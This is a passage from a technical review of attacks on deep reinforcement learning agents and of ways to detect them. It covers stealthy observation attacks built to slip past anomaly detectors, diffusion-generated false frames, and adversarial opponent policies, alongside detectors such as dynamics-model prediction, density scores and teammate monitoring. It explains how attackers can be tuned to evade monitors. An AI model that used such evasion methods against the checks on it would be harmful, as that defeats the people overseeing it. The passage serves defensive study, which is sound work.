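Suppose an operator accepts false alarms in 3% of episodes, and the divergence over one episode is 0.11 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Setting α = 0.03 and solving for β gives 0.18, so no test can detect more than about 18% of attacked episodes. The square-root bound given earlier is looser, at about 26%.

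The divergences of independent episodes add up, so a detector that can wait for more episodes has a higher ceiling. Here the 3% applies to the whole batch:

| Episodes observed | Total divergence (nats) | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 36% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 72% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 97% |

An attacker who needs only one episode to cause an accident can tolerate a divergence of 0.11, but one who wants to stay hidden for 100 episodes under the same 18% ceiling must keep the divergence to 0.0011 per episode.

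The bound covers tests of prediction error, action patterns and curvature, because they all compute their scores from the observations and actions. Russo and Proutiere had already used an information-theoretic measure of stealth for attackers who alter an agent's actions, in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021). They named attacks on observations as a next step.

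### What hiding costs the attacker

*Illusory Attacks*, by Franzmeyer and colleagues, gives a one-step example. The agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and each state calls for a different action. Suppose the right action earns 2 points in A and half a point in B, and the wrong one earns nothing.

| Attacker | Share of episodes in which the agent sees A | Average return |
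|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always reports the wrong state | 2/3 | 0 |
| Keeps the normal frequencies | 1/3 | 1/6 |

An attacker who always lies doubles the frequency of A. To keep it at 1/3, the attacker can still report B whenever the true state is A, but can report A in only half of the episodes that start in B. In the other half, the attacker must report B, and the agent earns its half point. Staying hidden therefore reduces the possible damage by a sixth.

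The example also shows that even the best test can fall well short of the bound. Always lying produces a divergence of 0.23 nats, for which the bound allows a detection rate of 29% at a false alarm rate of 3%. At that false alarm rate, the best test of a single report can raise the alarm on only some of the reports of A, which are twice as common under attack, so it catches 6% of attackers. Over 30 episodes, an alarm at 16 or more reports of A would catch about 96% of the attackers who always lie, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Counting reports doesn't help to detect the attacker who keeps the normal frequencies, however many episodes are counted.

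### Longer tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack perfectly illusory if the agent's observations differ from the true states but the histories have exactly the same distribution as those without an attack. They mention past attacks that fed pre-recorded, normal-looking input to surveillance cameras or to an industrial control panel, as in the Stuxnet malware attack. An agent is harder to fool with a recording because its observations should change in response to its actions.

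Perfect attacks, which leave the statistics of the observations unchanged, aren't possible in every environment. If a task always starts in the same known state and each action has exactly one possible result, the agent's actions determine every clean observation. Any false observation is then one the environment could not have produced. The attacker needs some uncertainty, such as a random starting position, to make false observations plausible.

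If no perfect attack exists, or if it would do too little harm, an attacker can accept a small divergence between histories with and without the attack. The paper calls this an ε-illusory attack, but ε limits that divergence, not the size of the perturbation, so "constrained attack" is a clearer name here.

Fully comparing history distributions would need a huge number of episodes, so Franzmeyer and colleagues split detection into two checks. The first tests whether each observation follows plausibly from the previous observation and action. The second looks for connections across longer stretches that the environment would not produce. Suppose a light turns red or green at random at every step, and an attacker keeps repeating the same sequence of ten random colours. A detector that examines only neighbouring steps would miss the attack because each change of colour looks normal, even though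 the colour at one step always matches the colour ten steps earlier.

### Tests in four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The detector was PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models described earlier, with a CUSUM rule to accumulate its scores and a false positive rate of about 3%. For comparison they ran the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues, which tries only to lower the agent's return. The table gives the average return, with the share of episodes that raised an alarm in brackets:

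| Task | No attack | Learned attacker | Constrained attack | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The learned attacker and the constrained one both had a perturbation budget of 0.2, on observations scaled by their largest value, while the perfect attacks had a budget of 1. When the budget was lowered from 0.2 to 0.05, the detector still caught 76% to 100% of standard attacks but at most 1.5% of constrained ones.

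The constrained attacker remained surprisingly harmful while staying hidden. It did about two thirds as much damage as the learned attacker on Pendulum and HalfCheetah, slightly more on Hopper, and nearly as much as the learned attacker on CartPole. The perfect attacks did much less harm on Hopper, perhaps because the robot's foot moves much the same way whatever the agent observes. Nobody had optimised these perfect attacks to lower the return, so a more harmful undetectable attack on Hopper may exist.

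The low detection rates for constrained attacks are weaker evidence than those for perfect attacks. Training penalized the attacker when a false observation differed from what the simulator would have produced next. PEDM measures almost the same difference using a learned model, so the experiment was close to testing PEDM against an attacker tuned to evade it.

The simulators are also deterministic once the random start is fixed. Clean play could never produce an observation that differs even slightly from the exact next state, so an attack that produces one has infinite true divergence. A detector with an exact copy of the simulator and unrounded readings could catch it immediately. The constrained attacks avoid detection because the detector's learned model has errors. A more accurate model would leave less room for these attacks but would not help against a perfect attack.

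Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared attacks by a detection-adjusted score, which counts the damage in any detected episode as zero. The constrained attacks did much better than the standard ones. But the score is accurate only if every alarm comes in time to prevent the damage. Under the learned attacker, a CartPole episode ended after about nine steps, which leaves an operator almost no time to respond.

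Making the agent more robust reduced the harm from constrained attacks but did not eliminate it. In an earlier version of the paper, these attacks scored 77 on a scale where 0 is harmless and 100 is roughly the worst result any attack achieved. Adding random noise to the agent's observations lowered the score to 65, and alternating training against an attacker lowered it to 72.

### Human viewers

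Ten graduate students watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole after seeing a clean introductory video of each task. They judged whether the system in each clip was the same as the one in the introduction. Nobody had told them about attacks. The table gives the share of clips they marked as different:

| Clip | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Learned attacker | 96.3% | 66.7% |
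| Constrained attack | 37.0% | 27.7% |

The students spotted the learned attacker easily in Pendulum and fairly often in CartPole, where the clips were only ten frames long. They flagged constrained attacks about as often as clean clips, but with about 120 judgments of each kind, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

People also wrongly flagged about a third of the clean clips, compared with 3% for the automatic detector. An operator watching a screen would therefore be a poor backup for the detector.

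### False images that fit the history

Illusory attacks do not scale to images, according to Sun and colleagues. Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate false frames, and they define what such a frame should achieve by comparing it with valid states, which are states the agent could reach by some sequence of play:

- A frame is *realistic* if it lies within a small distance of a valid state.
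- It *changes the meaning* if the nearest valid state differs from the true one.
- It is *history-aligned* if the nearest valid state could have followed the last few frames the agent saw.
- A run of frames is *trajectory-faithful* if it stays close to the true frames.

SHIFT has two versions. In the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the scene alone. SHIFT-I shows an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. Each gives up something:

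| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits the observed history | Stays close to the true frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel perturbations | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

SHIFT-O fits the history imperfectly because a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames is suspicious. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trilemma, based on existing attacks, and leave open whether another attack could do better on all three counts.

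History alignment is also a weaker requirement than statistical normality, because the next state only has to be possible, however rare, and small errors in the image don't count. An attacker could satisfy the definition by showing a one-in-a-thousand event ten times in a row, but a detector that tracked frequencies would flag the sequence. Other papers define concealment differently. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, measures how closely each altered frame resembles the original frame, which a detector does not have access to.

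Sun and colleagues tested six environments, including the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. Their defences included three kinds of robust training and the diffusion cleaners DP-DQN and DMBP. These are the average returns of agents using DMBP when SHIFT attacked at every step, next to those of an ordinary agent under no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no attack | DMBP under SHIFT-O | DMBP under SHIFT-I |
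|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 20 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 240 | 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −185 | −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

The paper's main result, a cut in reward of more than 50%, holds for most combinations of environment and defence but not all. In Freeway, agents with DMBP lost 35% of their reward under SHIFT-O and 44% under SHIFT-I, and in AirSim they lost 48% under SHIFT-O.

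SHIFT-O did far less harm when it could attack only a quarter of the steps. In Doom, agents with DMBP then earned 65 points instead of −185. SHIFT-I remained damaging at the same setting, with a return of −256, but the comparison is biased in its favor because it keeps showing imaginary frames between attacks, so the agent never gets back to the true ones.

### How well the image attacks evade detectors

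There is less evidence on detection than on damage. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured the distance between consecutive frames by how much brightness would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the next. One detector raised an alarm when this distance was far above its median on unperturbed frames for three steps in a row, and another applied a CUSUM rule to the distance. Both detectors caught pixel perturbations of 15/255 but missed the two versions of SHIFT.

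However, these are weak detectors. They ignore the agent's actions and don't predict the next frame, and they missed ordinary PGD perturbations of 1/255. The results only label each attack "detected" or "undetected", with no false positive rate.

Another test used DIRE, a method for detecting images generated by diffusion models. In Pong and Freeway, it flagged at least 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. DIRE uses a diffusion model's difficulty in reproducing an image as a sign that the image is real, and Sun and colleagues suspect that steering frames towards harmful actions makes them harder to reproduce. They trained the classifier only on clean frames and ordinary generated ones, so training it on SHIFT frames too might change the result.

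An autoencoder also reconstructed SHIFT's frames with the lowest error, about 1.0, compared with at least 3.4 for the other attacks. This is partly because SHIFT uses the same autoencoder to adjust its frames.

Sun and colleagues did not test visual foresight, an action-pattern detector such as AD3 or a detector built on a world model. There is reason to expect all three to struggle with SHIFT-I. Its diffusion model generates a plausible next frame from the frames the agent has already seen, and visual foresight makes its prediction from those same frames. An agent that responds sensibly to the generated frames may also produce a normal pattern of actions. SHIFT-O looks easier to detect, since a predicted frame that includes the pedestrian should differ from an observed frame that leaves the pedestrian out.

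### What the attacker needs

These attacks require a great deal of access. SHIFT needs the policy, the true state at every step, a clean copy of the environment, and a separate diffusion model for each new environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attacker the environment's transition function. A simulator already provides this function, but for a real robot or a city street someone has to learn it from data, and the attacker's model has to be accurate enough that the defender can't detect the difference using their own model.

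SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame on the graphics card used in the tests, which Sun and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. It would be too slow for the Atari agents described earlier, which have 67 milliseconds between decisions. Faster hardware could generate frames within that time, so the attack's slowness is not much of a defence in the long run.

Timing also limits the attacker. An attack that begins partway through an episode may cause one suspicious jump in the observations, as with the robot on a line, unless the environment is unpredictable enough at that moment to hide it.

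An attacker without a good model of the environment could replay recorded observations instead. The agent can detect this by making small random movements and checking whether the observations change accordingly. This check would not work against an illusory attacker, who sees each action and produces observations that match it.

### Information the attacker does not control

The bound applies to whatever the detector sees, so the way around it is to let the detector see more. Suppose the detector also receives a signal c from some other source. The divergence then splits into two parts:

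KL(P_0(h, c) ‖ P_ν(h, c)) = KL(P_0(h) ‖ P_ν(h)) + average of KL(P_0(c|h) ‖ P_ν(c|h))

The average is over clean histories h. A perfect illusory attack makes the first term 0 but has no effect on the second unless the attacker can also alter c.

In the two-state example, a cheap second sensor that identifies the true state correctly 90% of the time would disagree with the agent's observation in 10% of episodes without an attack. The attacker who keeps the normal frequencies can't be detected by any analysis of the original observations, but falsifies them in two thirds of episodes, which raises the disagreement to about 63%. An alarm at two or more disagreements in three episodes would have a false positive rate of 2.8% and catch about 70% of attacks.

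The extra signal helps only if it carries the right information and the agent knows how to use it. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in CartPole by leaving part of the observation, which they call reality feedback, out of the attacker's reach. An agent that had trained against an attacker earned 182 points out of 500 when its pole readings were true, but only 16 when its cart readings were true. An agent without that training earned about 10 points or fewer in either case. They measured only how well the agent acted and did not test whether a detector could use the true readings to raise an alarm. True pole readings could not reveal a constant offset in the cart's reported position, for example, because the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is on its track.

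Authentication is another option. A cryptographic signature lets the agent check that nobody has changed a reading since it left the sensor, and a counter or time stamp stops an attacker from resending old readings. Authentication doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the sensor or puts something in front of the camera.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could detect SHIFT-I if it saw a single true state before the attack succeeded, because the imaginary scene drifts so far from the real one. Receiving one authentic frame a second would therefore limit the deception to about a second. That may be long enough to cause a crash at a crossing, but not to lose a whole game of Pong.

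Reward can also serve as the outside signal. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) gives an agent one policy for normal conditions, another for attacks, and a master policy that chooses between them using the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the agent expected. If an attacker shows the agent a plausible but false state, the agent still receives lower rewards than it expected. To hide this, the attacker would have to keep showing states in which the agent expects rewards that low.

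The paper acknowledges that this detector is slow, because it can detect an attack only after the agent receives an unexpected reward. It may also need long periods of attack to learn to recognize one. In CartPole the agent earns one point per step until the pole falls, so the reward does not change before the failure. Many deployed agents receive no reward, and Franzmeyer and colleagues leave it out of the detector's history for that reason. If a system does compute a reward while running, it must use sensors the attacker cannot reach, or the attacker can falsify the reward as well as the observations.

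## Altered observations compared with unusual states caused by an opponent

An opponent can make an agent act badly without altering its observations, by moving into positions that the agent observes accurately but handles poorly. An operator could mistake this for an observation attack, because both can produce unfamiliar observations followed by bad actions. But in this case a second sensor or a cryptographic signature would confirm that the observations are genuine, and there is no unaltered version to recover because nothing was altered.

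### Opponents that win by moving strangely

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such opponents for contests between two simulated robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims were published agents that had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's weights and trained a new opponent for only 20 million steps to beat it. This training allowed unlimited play against the victim but did not use the victim's weights.

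As with Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, the frozen victim becomes part of the attacker's environment. If a is the victim's action, b is the attacker's action and T describes the physics of the game, the attacker faces these transition probabilities:

T_attacker(s′|s, b) = Σ_a π(a|s) · T(s′|s, a, b)

The attacker's action is now a legal move instead of a false observation, and the victim always observes the true result.

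In the game You Shall Not Pass, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. The adversarial blocker never stands up but falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then falls over without being touched. In a sumo contest, where falling over loses the game, the adversary kneels in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

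To check that the blocker works through what the runner sees, Gleave and colleagues hid it. They replaced its position in the runner's observations with fixed values from a typical starting position:

| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blocker hidden | 78% | 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner hurts its performance, but hiding the adversarial blocker makes it almost unbeatable, so the adversary is not physically stopping the runner.

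The attack was much less effective when the sumo wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because a four-legged adversary controls only 15 of the numbers in the victim's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of controlling fewer numbers.

Go-playing programs have a similar weakness. Researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat KataGo, a program stronger than the best human players, even though human amateurs can beat those opponents.

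### A bystander the robot can only see

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case between an observation attack and a hostile opponent. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks on the other side of a road. Neither can cross the road, so the human can affect the robot only through what the robot observes.

The robot observes both the state of its task and the human's position, but the next task state depends only on the current one and the robot's own action. By choosing where to walk, the human chooses part of the input to the robot's policy, much as an observation attacker would, except that the position the robot observes is always the human's real one. Since the best action is the same wherever the human is, a robot that ignored the human would perform just as well and would be immune to the attack.

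The robots had trained alongside a human who took random steps, and with that human they earned close to the maximum return of 6. When Lim and Soh trained the human to lower the robots' returns, the average return fell by up to 126%. The fall can exceed 100% because returns can be negative: a robot loses 0.005 points at every step, or 2.5 points over a full episode. Typically the human loitered near the edge of the map and the robot froze. The attack could also work against robots the human had not trained against, and in one case it cut such a robot's return by 6.05 points.

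The likely cause is a gap in the training data. A human who picks a new direction at every step rarely gets far from the starting point, so the robots had little experience of a human near the edge. Lim and Soh then trained robots alongside a human who kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time and so covered much more of the map. These robots had an average return of at least 5.27 in every pairing with an adversary. They still responded to the human's position, so they had probably learned to respond to it correctly.

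Bystanders can interfere in more ways in more complicated environments. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that take no part in the victim's task. The attackers do not know the victim's reward, so they are rewarded when the victim is damaged or delayed. The attacks reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. A neutral car can get in its victim's way, so these results don't show how much of the harm came from confusing the policy.

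### Why prediction errors may stay small

A transition detector such as PEDM does not know what the opponent is about to do, so it learns an average over the moves that opponents made in its training data:

p(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π_opp(b|s) · T(s′|s, a, b)

An adversarial opponent changes π_opp but not the physics T, so it is hard to classify under Nasvytis and colleagues' distinction between sensory and semantic anomalies. No observation is false, but if the opponent counts as part of the environment, the environment's behaviour has changed, which would make the anomaly semantic.

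The prediction error can rise because the opponent makes moves that normal opponents rarely make, or because the model was trained on few similar positions and predicts them badly. But it can also stay low. A blocker that lies still is easier to predict than one that runs, because its next position is almost the same as its current one, so PEDM might give lower scores than in a normal game while the runner is falling over.

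Visual foresight has a similar problem. If the blocker has been on the ground for several frames, an accurate predictor will predict that it is still there in the next frame. The policy then makes the same mistake on the predicted and observed frames, so the detector raises no alarm. The same can happen with a universal perturbation.

An attacker can also train for small prediction errors. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker that can act only through its own moves. They first identify critical states, in which replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most harm. In these states the attacker earns

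reward = ΔA − ΔO

where ΔO is the difference between the victim's next observation and the one a learned model predicted, and ΔA is the difference between the victim's next action and its predicted action. The attacker therefore does best when the victim sees almost what the model predicted but acts very differently. If the observation is off by 0.1 and the action by 0.8, the reward is 0.7.

Jiang and colleagues added this term to make the attack minimally invasive rather than to defeat a detector. But ΔO is close to the error that PEDM measures, so an opponent trained this way should be harder for PEDM to detect.

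One alternative is to measure how much the predictions of several models differ, without comparing them with what happens next. The models may disagree about an unfamiliar position even when the opponent is lying still in it.

### Curvature and action patterns

There is no clear reason for the curvature test to work against an adversarial opponent, because nobody has optimised the observation itself. The opponent optimises a whole sequence of moves to win, and the physics of its body limits what it can make the victim observe.

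Action patterns are more promising because they depend on what the victim does, whatever the cause. Lim and Soh's robot chooses from six actions, so AD3 could monitor it without modification. A robot that freezes partway to a box should soon produce an unusual table of action pairs, but so might a robot that meets a new but harmless obstacle. Much of the episode may also be over before the table changes enough to trigger an alarm.

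### Density and occupancy scores

A density detector estimates how common the current state was in clean play, rather than predicting anything, and raises an alarm if the state is too rare. This makes it the most direct test for an opponent that pushes the agent into unfamiliar states.

The simplest version uses the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how far a point is from the average while taking into account how the readings normally vary together. If μ is the vector of average readings and Σ is their covariance matrix, then

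D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Take two readings, the heights of a blocker's head and hips, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the scaled values x and y, and their correlation ρ. The formula becomes

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Head and hips usually rise and fall together, so suppose ρ = 0.8. Three postures then score as follows:

| Posture | Head | Hips | D² |
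|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | −2 | −2 | 4.4 |
| Bent over with hips raised | −2 | 2 | 40 |
| Lying down | −8 | −8 | 71 |

With the threshold of 9.21 from the cart example, the detector accepts the crouch and flags the other two postures. Each reading is equally far from its average in the first two rows, so a detector that ignored the correlation would give both postures a score of 8 and miss the second one.

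An occupancy detector adds the agent's action to the list of readings and computes the same distance. It can flag an ordinary action that the agent rarely takes in the current state. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* includes such a detector to cover unfamiliar states from which the next state is easy to predict. The detector scored well below the transition-based methods on sensor and actuator faults, but none of those tests involved an opponent.

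#### Evidence from the victim's activations

A detector can also apply density scores to the activations inside the policy network. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps while a victim played a normal opponent. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to this data:

p(h) = Σ_k w_k · N(h; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here h is the list of activations, and each Gaussian has its own weight, mean and covariance. The score is −log p(h), which is high when the activations are far from all 20 Gaussians.

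Adversarial opponents produced the least likely activations of any opponent tested, and their activations were more widely scattered than those produced by normal opponents. However, Gleave and colleagues compared average likelihoods and did not measure detection rates. Averages over 20,000 steps can differ clearly even if the scores at single steps overlap, so these results do not show how quickly a detector could identify an adversarial opponent.

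#### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking attacks

Opponents that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely as those the adversary produced, but they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. A density-based detector would therefore flag both, although only the adversary is dangerous. In humanoid sumo, even two normal opponents that were not used to fit the detector looked as unusual as the random one. A detector fitted to a single opponent may therefore be detecting any change of opponent.

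Fitting the detector to many normal opponents should reduce these false alarms. It would also widen the range of states the detector accepts, and an adversary could search that range for states where the policy plays badly. A density score measures only how common a state is, so it cannot flag a common state that the agent has never learned to handle.

A poorly chosen density model can also accept states the agent has never seen. Suppose normal opponents always stand about three metres to the victim's left or right, equally often. Their average position is straight ahead, so a single Gaussian gives an opponent standing there a D² of 0, the most normal score possible. A mixture with one Gaussian on each side would avoid this mistake.

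*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for compromised agents in a group by scaling each agent's activations to the same length, combining those from normal behaviour into a single average, and flagging agents whose activations are far from it. The detector updates this average slowly during use, which limits the influence of any compromised agent it has missed. The method needs access to the activations of every agent it monitors, so it suits an operator who runs the whole group better than an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent.

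### Detecting a hostile teammate

In cooperative tasks, agents can watch each other. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a recurrent network that predicts its teammates' actions from its own observations. If the network gives an action probability p(a), the action's score is

log [p(a) / max p]

Suppose the network predicts three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Taking the most likely action scores 0, and taking the least likely one scores log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. When the network gives all actions similar probabilities, every score is close to 0. The detector averages the scores over time and raises an alarm if the average falls too low.

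Kazari and colleagues tested this detector on attackers who altered a teammate's observations and on attackers who controlled the teammate's actions directly. The AUROCs, calculated over whole episodes, were:

| Task | Altered observations | Controlled actions |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 5 agents | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| StarCraft II, 10 agents | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Tag | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Foraging | 0.873 | 0.979 |

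On the larger StarCraft map, where episodes last up to 150 steps, the detector caught either attack in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero.

An attacker who knew about the detector usually had to do less damage to avoid it. In the foraging task, however, such an attacker did as much harm as the most damaging attack, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents' observations have too little in common for the agents to predict each other, or because the task requires such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins it.

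*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends the method to continuous actions. Each network predicts the mean and full covariance matrix of a Gaussian distribution over a teammate's next action. The same score then becomes −D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance between the predicted mean and the action taken.

For an action made up of d numbers, this score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 if the predictions are right. These values stay the same however much the predictions change from step to step, so the score suits a CUSUM rule. For a four-number action, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. If a teammate's actions start to score −6, each step adds about 2.8 standard deviations of evidence, minus the allowance. The detector also accumulates scores that are too high, so it can catch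 an attacker who always chooses the most typical action to avoid suspicion.

The next table gives the AUROC against five attackers, with the damage in brackets as a share of the damage done by the most harmful attacker:

| Attacker | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to lower the team's reward | 0.996 (100%) | 0.993 (100%) | 0.995 (100%) | 0.999 (100%) |
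| Aware of the detector, first version | 0.929 (89%) | 0.988 (99%) | 0.992 (90%) | 0.907 (91%) |
| Aware of the detector, second version | 0.954 (81%) | 0.968 (88%) | 0.912 (69%) | 0.876 (61%) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (66%) | 0.843 (91%) | 0.677 (66%) | 0.997 (18%) |
| Small changes to normal actions | 0.674 (32%) | 0.653 (31%) | 0.884 (27%) | 0.581 (9%) |

Kazari and colleagues' detector did well against the most harmful attack in every task, but their results don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In World Comm, random actions did two thirds as much damage as the most harmful attack, yet the detector's AUROC against them was only 0.677.

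Detection relied heavily on the covariance matrix. When the network treated the numbers in an action as independent, the AUROC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. The example of the blocker's head and hips showed the same effect, since only the correlation revealed the odd posture.

An agent could in principle use such a network to watch an opponent. But the agent knows how its teammates normally behave because they trained together, whereas a legitimate new opponent may play in a way the agent has never seen.

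### Measured results and expectations

No published study appears to have run the same detectors on a victim under both an observation attack and an attack by a hostile opponent. Kazari and colleagues' 2023 experiment comes closest, but in their second attack the attacker controls the agent that the detector is watching. The victim of an adversarial policy still chooses its own actions. The table below therefore separates what researchers have measured from what the detectors' designs suggest:

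| Detector | Measured: altered observations | Measured: hostile agent | Expected: hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight | Caught attacks computed for each frame, but some fixed patterns still ruined play | None | Low score if the opponent moves predictably |
| Transition prediction (PEDM) | Caught nearly all standard attacks but few designed to look normal | None | High or low, depending on how predictable the opponent is |
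| Curvature | Caught 69% to 100% of altered frames when the attacker was unaware of the test | None | No clear reason to change |
| Action patterns (AD3) | Perfect in Pong, weaker in Breakout | None | High if the victim freezes or acts oddly for long enough |
| Density of activations | AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 for large perturbations of a driving agent | Adversaries produced unlikely activations, but so did harmless random opponents | High for most unfamiliar opponents |
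| Density of states or state–action pairs | Tested on faults, not on computed attacks | None | High if the opponent causes rare states |
| Predictions by teammates | AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 | AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 when the attacker controlled a teammate's actions | May rise if the victim's actions surprise its teammates |

A detector that scores high under both threats cannot distinguish them, but an independent sensor can help. In the earlier example with two states, tampering raised the disagreement between the sensors from 10% to about 63%. A hostile opponent would leave it at 10%, because both sensors measure the same true state. If the density score is high and the sensors agree as often as usual, the unusual state is probably real.

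### Responding when the observation is true

Lin and colleagues replace an altered observation with a predicted frame, and *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* replaces it with a denoised one. Both are estimates of the true observation. If the observation was already true, a perfect correction would leave it unchanged, and the agent would make the same mistake. An imperfect correction could be dangerous. For example, when a real car swerves in front of the agent, a frame predicted from earlier ones may show the car still in its own lane.

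The experiment with the hidden blocker shows that a false observation can help an agent that can do its task without the information it loses. Suppose a detector raises its alarm at the start of a game and the runner then ignores the blocker's position. If the alarm is real, the runner's chance of winning rises from 14% to 99%. If the alarm is false, it falls from 53% to 22%. Hiding the blocker therefore raises the runner's average chance of winning when more than 31/(31 + 85), or about 27%, of the alarms are real. The detector would not have to be very precise, but it would have to raise the alarm before the runner falls.

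Stopping works whether or not the observation is true, but what the agent loses by stopping depends on the rules. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner that stops loses, because the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to reach the line. A sumo wrestler that just stays on its feet might get a draw against an opponent that kneels and waits. When the hostile agent is a teammate, the others can exclude it or stop relying on it.

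After an alarm, the victim can also train against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues found that this cut the adversarial blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both worked better, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose to 57%. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. These adversaries tripped the runner by lying on the ground, so hiding their position from it would probably no longer help.
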